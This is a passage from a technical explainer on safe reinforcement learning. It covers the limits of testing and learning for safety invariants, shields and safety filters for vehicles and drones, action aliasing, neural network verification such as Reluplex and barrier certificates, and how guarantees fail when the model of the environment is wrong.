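But a single guided test can be very misleading. Suppose the braking network always crashes in low sun, which affects one approach in 10,000. Earlier versions of the network mostly crashed on wet roads, so the predictor gives low-sun approaches a failure probability of 0.0001 and all others 0.01. The square roots are 0.01 and 0.1, so the guided test samples low-sun approaches a tenth as often as they occur in ordinary use. In 10,000 runs, random testing has a 63% chance of finding the fault. The guided test has about a 10% chance, and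 when it misses the fault, it estimates a failure rate of zero.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier agents. The assumption that the failures are similar held well in their two tasks, but it cannot be checked for a failure that nobody has seen.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no crash shows only that the tested cases were safe, as with the Atari agents that passed from 30 starts. The $3/N$ rule doesn't apply to the raw number of tested cases, because they weren't a random sample of ordinary use.

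Turning tests into a proof requires extra knowledge. Suppose a deterministic vehicle approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, starting between 45 and 100 metres away, and engineers know that moving the start by one centimetre changes the final gap by at most three centimetres. They test a start every 10 centimetres, which takes 551 runs. Every start in between is within 5 centimetres of a tested one, so its final gap differs by at most 15 centimetres. If the vehicle stops more than 15 centimetres short of the wall in all 551 runs, it also stops short of the wall from every other start in the range.

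This is a worst-case guarantee, but it depends on the limit of three centimetres per centimetre. That limit comes from analysing the vehicle and the network, and no number of runs can establish it. A network that brakes only when some internal value crosses a threshold may have no such limit. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of variables, reaching about $3 \times 10^{16}$ for six variables with 551 values each.

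### Two environments that look the same

Unlike testing, learning can change the agent's behaviour in response to observations. Even so, Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to find a safe policy within a fixed amount of experience.

A PAC-MDP guarantee, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", applies to a learner that acts in an unknown environment and after each step outputs the policy it currently ranks best. The user chooses an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a confidence level. With that confidence, at most $N$ of these policies have a probability of staying safe forever that is more than $\varepsilon$ below the highest achievable. The number $N$ can depend on $\varepsilon$, the confidence level, the size of the specification and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because these are unknown.

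The proof uses a very small environment, which we can picture as a delivery vehicle that drives route A every day and can switch permanently to route B at any time. One route is perfectly safe, and on the other the vehicle crashes with probability $\delta$ each day.

| Environment | Daily chance of no crash on A | Daily chance of no crash on B | Chance of never crashing if it stays on A | Chance of never crashing if it switches at once |
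|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1-\delta$ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $1-\delta$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros appear because the chance of surviving $n$ days on the dangerous route is $(1-\delta)^n$, which shrinks towards zero however small $\delta$ is. Lowering A's daily chance of survival from 1 to $1-\delta$ and raising B's to 1 reverses the best choice, so the policy that was certain to stay safe is now certain to crash eventually. No policy does well in both environments. If the vehicle tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, it has a 50% chance of staying safe in each, which is not enough for any $\varepsilon$ below one half.

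Now suppose that a learner makes the promise with 90% confidence and $N$ = 1,000,000. The contradiction arises as follows:

1. Look at the first 2,000,001 policies it names, and let $\delta$ be $5 \times 10^{-8}$. In either environment, the chance that no crash occurs in that time is at least 90%.
2. The promise also holds with a probability of at least 90%, so with a probability of at least 80% the learner keeps its promise without having seen a crash.
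3. Without a crash, its experience is the same as in a third environment where both routes are safe. In that environment, the learner must therefore have at least an 80% chance of naming mostly policies that suit environment 1, and at least an 80% chance of naming mostly policies that suit environment 2.
4. No policy suits both, so these two events exclude each other. But their probabilities add up to at least 160%, which is impossible.

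A larger $N$ doesn't help, because the same argument works with a smaller $\delta$. For any promised amount of experience, there is an environment whose danger is too rare to show up in time.

Learning algorithms do have PAC-MDP guarantees for discounted reward, which is easier to learn because it gives little weight to late failures. In the example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a penalty of 1 for a crash, the dangerous route's expected discounted penalty is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so a learner that picks this route is nearly optimal by that measure. A designer could instead use the long-run average of a reward that is 1 before a failure and 0 afterwards. This expresses the safety requirement exactly, but the impossibility result applies to it too.

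### Finite and infinite horizons

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, found that a learner can have an efficient guarantee of this type for a requirement in linear temporal logic if and only if the requirement is *finitary*. A requirement is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "No crash in the next 1,000 steps" is finitary, while "never crash" and "eventually reach the loading bay" are not.

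For requirements that are not finitary, they construct pairs of environments similar to the two routes and derive a minimum number of samples:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\eta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the one informative event, and $\eta$ is the permitted chance of learning a bad policy. For $\eta = 0.05$, the minimum is about $2.3/p$, so an event with a probability of one in a billion requires at least about 2.3 billion samples. This is close to the $3/N$ rule because in both cases nobody can learn from an event that hasn't happened yet. The bound holds even if the learner has a perfect simulator and can start it in any state and try any action there, unless the learner can also read the probabilities from the simulator's code.

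Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on small examples. When they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 in one example, the algorithms needed many more samples to find a good policy reliably. In practice $p$ is unknown, so nobody can tell when such an algorithm has taken enough samples.

Since no machine runs forever, a designer might settle for a finite horizon. A vehicle that will drive for 1,000 hours, at ten steps a second, needs an invariant that holds for 36 million steps. That requirement is finitary, so the impossibility result no longer applies. The learner can then be guaranteed to produce a policy that is probably within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which still allows some crashes. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, even testing the finished policy would take about 3,000 complete lifetimes without a crash, or three million hours.

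### Knowledge that makes learning possible

The impossibility proofs rely on making $\delta$ arbitrarily small, so they fail if very small probabilities can be ruled out in advance. Suppose every transition in a finite model is either impossible or has a probability of at least 0.001. A learner that tries an action 3,000 times in some state without seeing a particular outcome can be 95% confident that the outcome is impossible. To have the same confidence about 1,000 such transitions at once, it needs about 9,900 trials for each.

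*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an algorithm that relies on a related quantity, the *recurrence time* $T$. Every run of a finite system eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, such as the states of one of the two routes or a crash. The recurrence time is long enough that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of that length has visited every state of such a group twice, so the first $T$ steps most likely show how the run will behave forever. Given $T$, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with $T$, the size of the environment, $1/\varepsilon$ and the confidence demanded.

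A designer who doesn't know $T$ can bound it using the smallest positive transition probability $p_{\min}$ and the number of states $|S|$:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/2)}{\ln\!\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}$$

For ten states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about $10^{12}$ steps, or more than 3,000 years at ten steps a second. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but the designer would need another way to know that.

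Alur and colleagues mention that knowing which transitions are possible also restores guarantees. This is a lot to know, since in a finite model it is all the backward algorithm needs to compute the states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty. The agent could then learn the transition probabilities to earn more reward, without ever leaving those states.

The source of such knowledge is less clear. The rules of a board game supply it, but for a vehicle it has to come from physics and engineering, and a continuous disturbance such as wind has no smallest positive probability. Experience cannot supply it, because the claim that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.001 also covers outcomes that nobody has seen.

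### When a mistake is final

Perez and colleagues' algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it were certain to succeed. This makes it explore, and it eventually learns which actions do lead to success. Exploring this way is harmless in a simulator, where the learner can start again after a crash, but a real vehicle that treated every untried manoeuvre as safe would soon crash.

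*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) studies agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because an action that has always been bad might later turn out to be excellent. The paper proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

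Exploring less often over time doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent tries a random action on day $t$ with probability $1/t$. The expected number of experiments in the first million days is only about 14, but it grows without limit, so if one of the actions is fatal, the agent will eventually try it. If the probability falls faster, as $1/t^2$, the expected total is fewer than two experiments. The agent may survive, but it may also never discover the best action, so the guarantee no longer holds.

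Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead give the agent a mentor, such as a human operator. When the agent expects to learn a lot from exploring, it lets the mentor choose the action. This gives a more modest guarantee that the agent's performance will approach or exceed the mentor's. The mentor has to supply the prior knowledge of which actions to avoid.

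In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how often such an agent has to ask for help. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. It can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking in a constant fraction of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

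They also prove a positive result under two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour in one situation must be informative about similar situations, and the mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are not fatal. Under these conditions, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero.

Similarity between situations can limit how often the agent asks for help. In a simplified example, one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the agent asks whenever the current situation is more than 0.01 away from all those it has asked about before. It then asks at most 100 times, however long it runs. With five such numbers, the limit rises to ten billion, which is why the mentor's policy must also be simple. The designer must choose the right measure of similarity, because two camera images of a road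 can be nearly identical even though one shows a thin sheet of ice.

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. An agent that learns from a driver who crashes once in a million approaches is likely to crash about as often. For human drivers, at least, accident statistics cover trillions of miles, which is enough to estimate the rate.

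## How can a learned agent be held to an invariant?

Once engineers know which states are safe, they can keep an agent within them either by checking each action while the agent runs and replacing any that would leave the safe set, or by proving that the trained network never chooses such an action. Both approaches need a model of the environment. The first is easier to apply to a large network because the check does not require analyzing the network's internals.

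### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A shield uses a finite model in which the backward algorithm has already found the safe states. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that keep the agent in those states, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two places to put the shield. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

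A pre-shield suits algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Versions of DQN and PPO do this. DQN takes the highest-scoring action that remains, and PPO sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest. A pre-shield can be hard to build into an algorithm that has no such version.

A post-shield works with any agent but can disturb learning. Overwriting actions may slow exploration, although the shield can limit this by picking an action similar to the requested one, or the agent's second choice. Overwriting can also corrupt the training records. Suppose the agent requests acceleration near a wall, the shield brakes instead, and the vehicle stops safely and earns a reward. If the record lists "accelerate" next to that reward, the agent learns that accelerating near walls earns a reward. The article therefore recommends crediting the reward to the action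 that the shield chose. Even with the wrong record, the vehicle stays safe while the shield is in place, because the shield will keep replacing acceleration with braking, but the vehicle will drive into the wall if someone removes the shield.

Neither kind of shield interferes with an agent that chooses only safe actions. Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends all its time in states where it can still succeed, but they can also slow it down because the agent may learn something useful from unsafe states. A shield also needs a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the system ends up in an unsafe state anyway.

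### A filter for the braking vehicle

A *safety filter* does the same job as a shield but works directly on continuous states. Suppose the vehicle, with $b = 5$ metres per second squared, is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the agent selects an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The vehicle would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. It would then need another $21^2/10 = 44.1$ metres to stop.

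If the wall is 60 metres away, 49.75 metres would remain after the half second, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows the request. If the wall is 50 metres away, only 39.75 metres would remain, so the filter brakes instead. After half a second of full braking, the vehicle is moving at 17.5 metres per second. It has about 40.6 metres left and needs about 30.6 to stop. The agent can then make its next request.

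Full braking is the most cautious replacement, but coasting would also have been safe. From 50 metres, half a second of coasting leaves 40 metres, just enough to stop from 20 metres per second. A filter that picks the safe action closest to the agent's request would therefore coast. Coasting interferes less with the agent now but leaves full braking as the only safe action at the next step.

### What different filters compute

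Oh and colleagues distinguish three main types of filter, which differ in what they compute at each step.

A *barrier-function filter* takes a known function $h$ and, among the actions that don't let $h$ fall too fast, looks for the one closest to the request. For the vehicle, this constraint is the acceleration limit calculated earlier, so the filter starts slowing the vehicle well before it has to.

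A *predictive filter* simulates the future at every step. In its simplest form, it simulates the requested action followed by a fixed fallback plan, and allows the action if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Other versions search for a good plan instead of using a fixed one. A poor plan can make the filter reject actions that a better plan would allow. If the fallback were braking at half strength, the vehicle would need 88.2 metres to stop from 21 metres per second, and the filter would reject the request even from 60 metres.

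Before the agent runs, a *reachability-based filter* computes the value $V$ of every state, which is the lowest margin that the agent can still guarantee from there. While the agent runs, the filter only has to look up the value of the state that the request leads to.

| Filter | Work at every step | Response at 60 m | Response at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function ($\kappa = 0.5$) | Find the closest action within the limit on $\dot h$ | Brake at 2.5 m/s² | Brake at 3.75 m/s² |
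| Predictive | Simulate the request, then full braking | Allow: the vehicle stops 5.65 m short | Brake: it would need 4.35 m more |
| Reachability | Look up $V$ after the request | Allow: $V = 5.65$ | Brake: $V = -4.35$ |

The last two agree because full braking is the best fallback for this vehicle. The barrier filter is more restrictive, but only because of the choice of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 5$, it would allow the acceleration even from 50 metres. Accelerating from there is safe if the filter can intervene again almost immediately, but not if the vehicle must carry out the action for a full half second.

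### Two experiments with a delivery drone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests pre-shields on two tasks in which a drone must deliver a package across a grid. In the first task, another drone shares the airspace. The shield's model represents the other drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee covers anything that drone might do. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step.

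Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent. The shield prevented collisions with the other drone, so the agent did not have to learn the hard part of the task. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too and reached about the same reward.

The second task has buildings and wind but no other drone. At each move, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The researchers tried shields that limited the probability of a crash within 20 steps to 0%, 3% and 5%. Without a shield, the agent learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route. With the 3% and 5% limits, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With the 0% limit, it flew all the way round them.

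Stricter limits led to fewer crashes, as expected. But the agents with the 3% and 5% limits also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the agent with the 0% limit. So a shield can help an agent find a better route, but ruling out all risk here forced the drone to take a longer path, which lowered its reward.

### When every step is within the limit but the run is not

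The shields in the wind experiment allow an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a crash within the limit afterwards. The article uses a small puzzle to show that this rule doesn't limit the risk of the whole run.

Suppose an agent makes four moves, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 10%. At each move it can choose action A, which is always safe, or action B, which leads to a crash 6% of the time. The agent can choose B at most once, because choosing it twice raises the total risk to $1 - 0.94^2$, or about 11.6%.

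At the first move, the shield evaluates B. If the agent chooses B now and A from then on, the risk is 6%, so the shield allows it. If the drone survives, the same calculation at the second move gives the same result, because it no longer counts the risk already taken. An agent that always chooses B is therefore never blocked, and crashes in about 22% of its runs.

One obvious repair is for the shield to track whether the agent has used its one risky move and forbid B from then on. That keeps the run within the limit, but the article notes that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Another is to forbid B altogether, which works in this example but could leave the agent with no permitted action in other problems. The article instead uses the shield that allows B every time and acknowledges its drawback.

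### Why no shield solves the puzzle completely

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) look for a shield that keeps every agent within the risk limit and never interferes with an agent that already respects it. When the limit is zero, an ordinary shield does both. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states for which no shield, even one with memory, does both.

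The proof fits into a story about a junction. Traffic sends a vehicle left or right with equal probability. On either road the vehicle can stop or drive on, and driving on always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. Consider three agents:

- The first drives on if it goes left and stops if it goes right. It crashes half the time, so it respects the limit.
- The second stops if it goes left and drives on if it goes right. It also respects the limit.
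- The third always drives on, so it always crashes.

A limit on probability applies across all possible runs, but a shield observes only the current one. Suppose the vehicle has gone left and the agent chooses to drive on. The shield cannot observe what the agent would have done on the right-hand road. If the shield blocks the agent, it interferes with the first agent unnecessarily. If it allows the agent to continue, it must block driving on along the right-hand road, because otherwise the third agent would crash every time, but this interferes with the second agent.

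Designers therefore have to give up part of one property. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other path. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far and intervenes once the total exceeds the allowance. This shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it cannot guarantee that the agent stays within the risk limit. A pessimistic shield guarantees the limit by assuming the worst about the other paths, but in their tests it permitted hardly more than an ordinary shield.

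A third kind starts as an ordinary shield and gains permissions one at a time. The program goes through a log of situations and requested actions, and adds a permission only if even the most dangerous agent the shield would then allow respects the limit. At the junction, if "drive on" on the left road comes first in the log, the shield permits it and later refuses the same action on the right.

The program can also add permissions to such a shield while the agent is in use, but it must wait until a run ends. Heck and colleagues prove that updating after every step can permit an unsafe agent even if each successive shield is safe on its own, which is another form of the puzzle of action B.

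They compared the shields on several tasks. The table shows results for the smaller of two drone delivery tasks, with a limit of 20% and an agent trained only to maximize reward.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary, no risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| Judges each step separately | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
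| Built while in use | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, ignores history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield that evaluated each step separately never intervened, although the agent was over the limit. The shield built from a log used the allowance almost exactly and let through about three times as many choices as the ordinary shield. Most of that gain disappeared when the shield had no memory of the history. The largest model in these tests had about 87,000 states. All the shields except the ordinary one need the correct transition probabilities.

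### Does filtering cost performance?

A filter can make an agent worse at its task, as engineers often object. If the filter is added only after training, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions that the filter overrides, making the machine jerk back and forth. Training with the filter in place should avoid this, but several researchers have reported that hard constraints during training limit what the agent can learn.

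Oh and colleagues prove that this is not inevitable. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter $\phi$, which takes a state and a requested action and returns the action to carry out. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the system in the largest controlled-invariant set. For every state $s$ in that set, a perfect filter satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for all } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for all } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

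The filter always returns a safe action, and it never changes an action that is already safe. The theorem has three parts:

1. If the agent trains with such a filter, no run ever leaves the safe set, however bad the agent is.
2. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter in place.
3. An agent that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

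The third part follows from comparing two calculations of the best possible value. With the filter, the agent may ask for anything, but only the filtered action counts. Without the filter, a safe agent may choose only from the safe actions. The two calculations give the same result for any estimate $V$ of future return:

$$\max_{a \in A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)]\big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]\big\}$$

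The two calculations agree because the filter can output every safe action and no others. Discounting makes repeated application of either calculation converge to a single solution, so the best values are equal too.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the rewards don't change over time, that every run starts in the safe set, and that a perfect filter exists. The second part also needs an algorithm that converges. Tabular Q-learning converges under suitable conditions, but there is no general proof that learning with deep networks does.

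The theorem compares the agent with the best *safe* policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall. In the delivery example with a crash penalty of 1,000, the shortcut averages 108.89 points per trip and the safe route 100, so a perfect filter, which blocks the shortcut, loses the agent 8.89 points per trip. The theorem guarantees only that the agent loses nothing more. The drone's longer route under the 0% limit is a loss of the same kind. A filter that uses too small a safe set adds a further loss, for example by requiring the vehicle to keep 80 metres from the wall when 40 would do.

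### Filtered training in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car has to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it has to drive fast along a circle inside a square of walls. The car observes 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, too many for the exact grid method for reachability, which becomes impractical beyond about six. So the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy that tries to stay safe and a network that estimates $V$, and built two filters from them.

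The first filter relies on the network's estimate of $V$. It reduced violations during training compared with two unfiltered methods, but did not eliminate them. The second filter simulates the requested action, followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allows the request only if the simulated car nearly stops without a collision. With this filter, none of the five training runs on either task had a violation. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the networks being accurate, because a bad safety policy only makes the filter reject more requests.

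The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as unfiltered soft actor-critic and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and earned clearly more than the others. Driving fast near walls in that task brings high rewards but many crashes, so the filter saved the agent a lot of useless exploration. The difference was smaller on the goal task, where the direct route is often clear.

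The count of violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 or 150,000 steps. It excludes the training of the safety policy, which took another two million steps in the simulator. That is acceptable for a simulated car, and engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks in the same environment, but nobody could train a filter this way on a real road. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiment shows that the approach can work with an approximate filter but does not test the theorem directly.

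### When different requests have the same effect

A theorem about the best policy doesn't establish how easily an agent will find it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, and identify a problem they call *action aliasing*.

For example, when the vehicle is at 50 metres, the closest safe action to any acceleration is coasting. Suppose the agent requests an acceleration of 2, but the best action is to brake gently at 1. Many algorithms improve a policy by checking whether a slightly different request would bring more reward. But requests of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 all lead to coasting and bring the same reward. Nothing in the reward indicates that the request should be lower, so the agent may keep requesting 2 forever.

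Developers can connect such a filter to training in two ways, and both have this problem. They can treat the filter as part of the environment, in which case the estimated returns become flat across the unsafe actions. Or they can treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate how its output changes with the requested action, but that change is zero in some directions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same either way. In their experiments, the second method had more trouble with policies that always choose the same action in a given state, and some of its training runs failed to converge. In the first method, errors in the estimated returns can help, because they may leave a slight slope where the true values are flat.

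A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight $w$ times the squared distance between the requested and executed actions. The table shows average returns (higher is better) for two training algorithms, A2C and TD3, with the filter as part of the environment. The tasks are balancing a pendulum, balancing a small drone (a quadrotor), steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use.

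| Task and algorithm | No penalty | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Obstacles, TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Energy, TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |

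The penalty rescued one agent, helped another and made the energy agent worse at every weight. Unlike the crash penalties discussed earlier, this penalty only lowers reward if its weight is badly chosen, because the filter keeps the agent safe whatever the weight. But the designer still has to find a good weight by trial and error.

On the pendulum task, A2C without a penalty triggered the filter about 170 times per run and scored −177. With the same filter, A2C scored about −7 when the researchers added the distance between the proposed and filtered actions to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Good performance was therefore possible with the filter, and the first agent had failed to learn it. Such changes let policies with a built-in filter match or beat the alternative for TD3, though training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

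These experiments compare ways of training behind a filter and give no results for an unfiltered agent. Together with the theorem, they suggest that the objection holds for training but not for the final limit on performance. A pre-shield avoids aliasing because the agent never selects an unsafe action, but listing all the safe actions is harder when they form a continuous range.

### Bounding a network's outputs

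The second way to hold an agent to an invariant is to analyse the trained network itself. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a statement about all inputs in some region, such as "whenever the wall is 60 to 68 metres away and the speed is 19 to 21 metres per second, the network brakes at 2 or more".

Most verifiers are designed for networks made of weighted sums and *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its output is $\max(0, x)$. Here is a tiny network for the vehicle, with two such units:

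$$\text{braking} = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 5), \qquad x = v - \tfrac{d}{4}$$

The network brakes at strength $x$, but never below 0 or above 5. In the region above, $x$ lies between 2 and 6. The simplest method passes these bounds through the network. The first unit's output lies between 2 and 6 and the second's lies between 0 and 1, so their difference, which is the braking strength, lies between 1 and 6. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the network brakes at 2 or more. The method does not account for both units depending on the same $x$, so it combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other.

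*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of the connection by enclosing each uncertain unit's output between straight lines. For $x$ between 2 and 6, the second unit's output is at most $(x-2)/4$, so braking is at least $x - (x-2)/4$. This bound is lowest at $x = 2$, where it equals 2, so the proof succeeds.

A third method is to split the region into cases. If $x$ is at most 5, the second unit returns zero and braking equals $x$, which is at least 2. If $x$ is above 5, braking is 5. Within each case the network is linear, so the answer is exact. However, the number of cases can double with every unit. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to exact verification.

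### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of the splitting. The paper tests it on networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so a verifier that split on every unit could face $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

The solver looks for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property is false. All the weighted sums become linear equations, which the standard simplex method can solve quickly. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily lets a ReLU unit's output be inconsistent with its input and corrects the mismatch as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and for many properties most units never need a split. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the solver to study how small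 input changes affect networks, calls the procedure "sound and complete", meaning that its proofs are correct and that, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

Reluplex handled networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, but these still had only a few hundred units. The policies in Oh and colleagues' experiments have two layers of 256 units, which is modest for deep reinforcement learning.

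### From single decisions to whole runs

A statement about the network's outputs is not yet a safety invariant, because whether the vehicle stops in time depends on what happens over the next few seconds. The tiny network brakes at 2 or more throughout the region, but the vehicle can still hit the wall. If it is 2.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second, full braking would only just stop it in time. The network brakes at only 4.4, then more gently as the vehicle slows down, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 2.7 metres per second.

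The network's action determines the next state, which is the network's next input, so a proof about the controller must include the environment. A verifier can track boxes of states from step to step, as Kresse and colleagues did for the docking and cruise control agents, but after many steps the boxes may be too large for the verifier to prove anything.

The other option is to find an inductive invariant for this particular network. For the tiny network, the condition $v^2 \le 2bd$ doesn't work, as the crash from 2.5 metres shows. But for speeds up to 10 metres per second, a stricter condition does, namely $v \le d/2$. Let $h = d/2 - v$, and suppose that the network adjusts the brakes continuously. There are only two cases, because in this set the network never needs to brake harder than 5:

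- If the network brakes, then $\dot h = -v/2 + (v - d/4) = -h/2$.
- If it doesn't, then $v \le d/4$ and $\dot h = -v/2$, which is at least $-h/2$.

In both cases $h$ shrinks no faster than $e^{-t/2}$, so it never goes below zero and the vehicle never hits the wall. At 10 metres per second, proving this network safe instead of overriding it requires 20 metres of room, whereas full braking would need 10.

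### Learned certificates

Finding $h = d/2 - v$ was easy with two units and two variables. For larger systems, researchers train a second network to represent $h$, which they call a *neural barrier certificate*. They train it to satisfy three conditions at sampled states: $h$ is at least zero wherever a run can start, is negative wherever the system has failed, and never falls too fast under the agent's policy. In a *neural control barrier function*, the last condition only requires that some available action keep $h$ from falling too fast, so engineers can also use it in a filter.

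Training on sampled states doesn't prove that the conditions hold between them, so a verifier must then check the conditions everywhere. If it finds a state where one of them fails, developers can add that state to the training data and retrain. A certificate that passes the check is valid regardless of how it was produced.

The check is harder than bounding an output because it also involves the slope of $h$ and the equations of motion. With ReLU units, $h$ is made of linear pieces. By Nagumo's theorem, it is enough to check the pieces that cross $h = 0$, with extra care along the edges where two pieces meet. Another approach divides the states into boxes and bounds the slope and the motion in each one. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the condition holds in a box, the verifier splits it, so the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as it does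 for reachability grids.

Recent work tries to reduce the computation this takes. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the straight-line bounds described above. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports better performance than existing methods, particularly for systems with many state variables. The scale is still limited. The test problems in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that includes verification of systems with neural network controllers, have had up to about a dozen state variables and controllers of a few hundred units. The simulated cars in Safety Gymnasium have 40 or 72 observations, well beyond that scale.

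For most deep agents, a filter is therefore the more practical choice. It can also protect the agent while it learns, and it still works after retraining, whereas a proof about a network has to be repeated whenever the weights change. Once training is over, the advantages of a proof are that the machine needs no second component that must work at every step, and no sudden override can take the agent into situations it has never practised. If the system is small enough for both, engineers can use a filter during training and then verify the finished network.

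## Where do worst-case guarantees stop holding?

A proof that the vehicle never hits the wall assumes that the brakes work as the model describes, the sensors register the wall, the failure set includes every harm that matters, and the vehicle starts with enough room to stop. If any of these assumptions is false, the vehicle can crash even though the proof contains no mistake.

### When the model of the brakes is wrong

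Suppose engineers built the vehicle's filter for $b = 5$ metres per second squared, and rain reduces the strongest possible braking to 3. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle now needs $20^2/6 \approx 66.7$ metres to stop. The filter still calculates 40 metres, so it classifies the vehicle as safe when the wall is 60 metres away. If the vehicle braked fully from there, it would still hit the wall at about 6.3 metres per second. If the filter let it continue at 20 metres per second until the wall was 40 metres away, it would hit at about 12.6 metres per second.

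Planning for $b = 3$ restores the guarantee on both wet and dry roads, because stronger braking only shortens the stopping distance. The vehicle must then keep two-thirds more distance at 20 metres per second, even on dry roads. If it has only 40 metres of room, it can't exceed 15.5 metres per second. On ice with $b = 1$, it would need 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so at some point the designer has to leave the worst surfaces out of the class $E$.

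A single missing transition can make a finite model fail the same way. In the drone example, flying north from cell 4A is unsafe only because the wind can push the drone into the building at 5B. If the model left out the wind, the shield would permit the move. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that a shield's correctness depends on the model being correct.

### When the camera misses the wall

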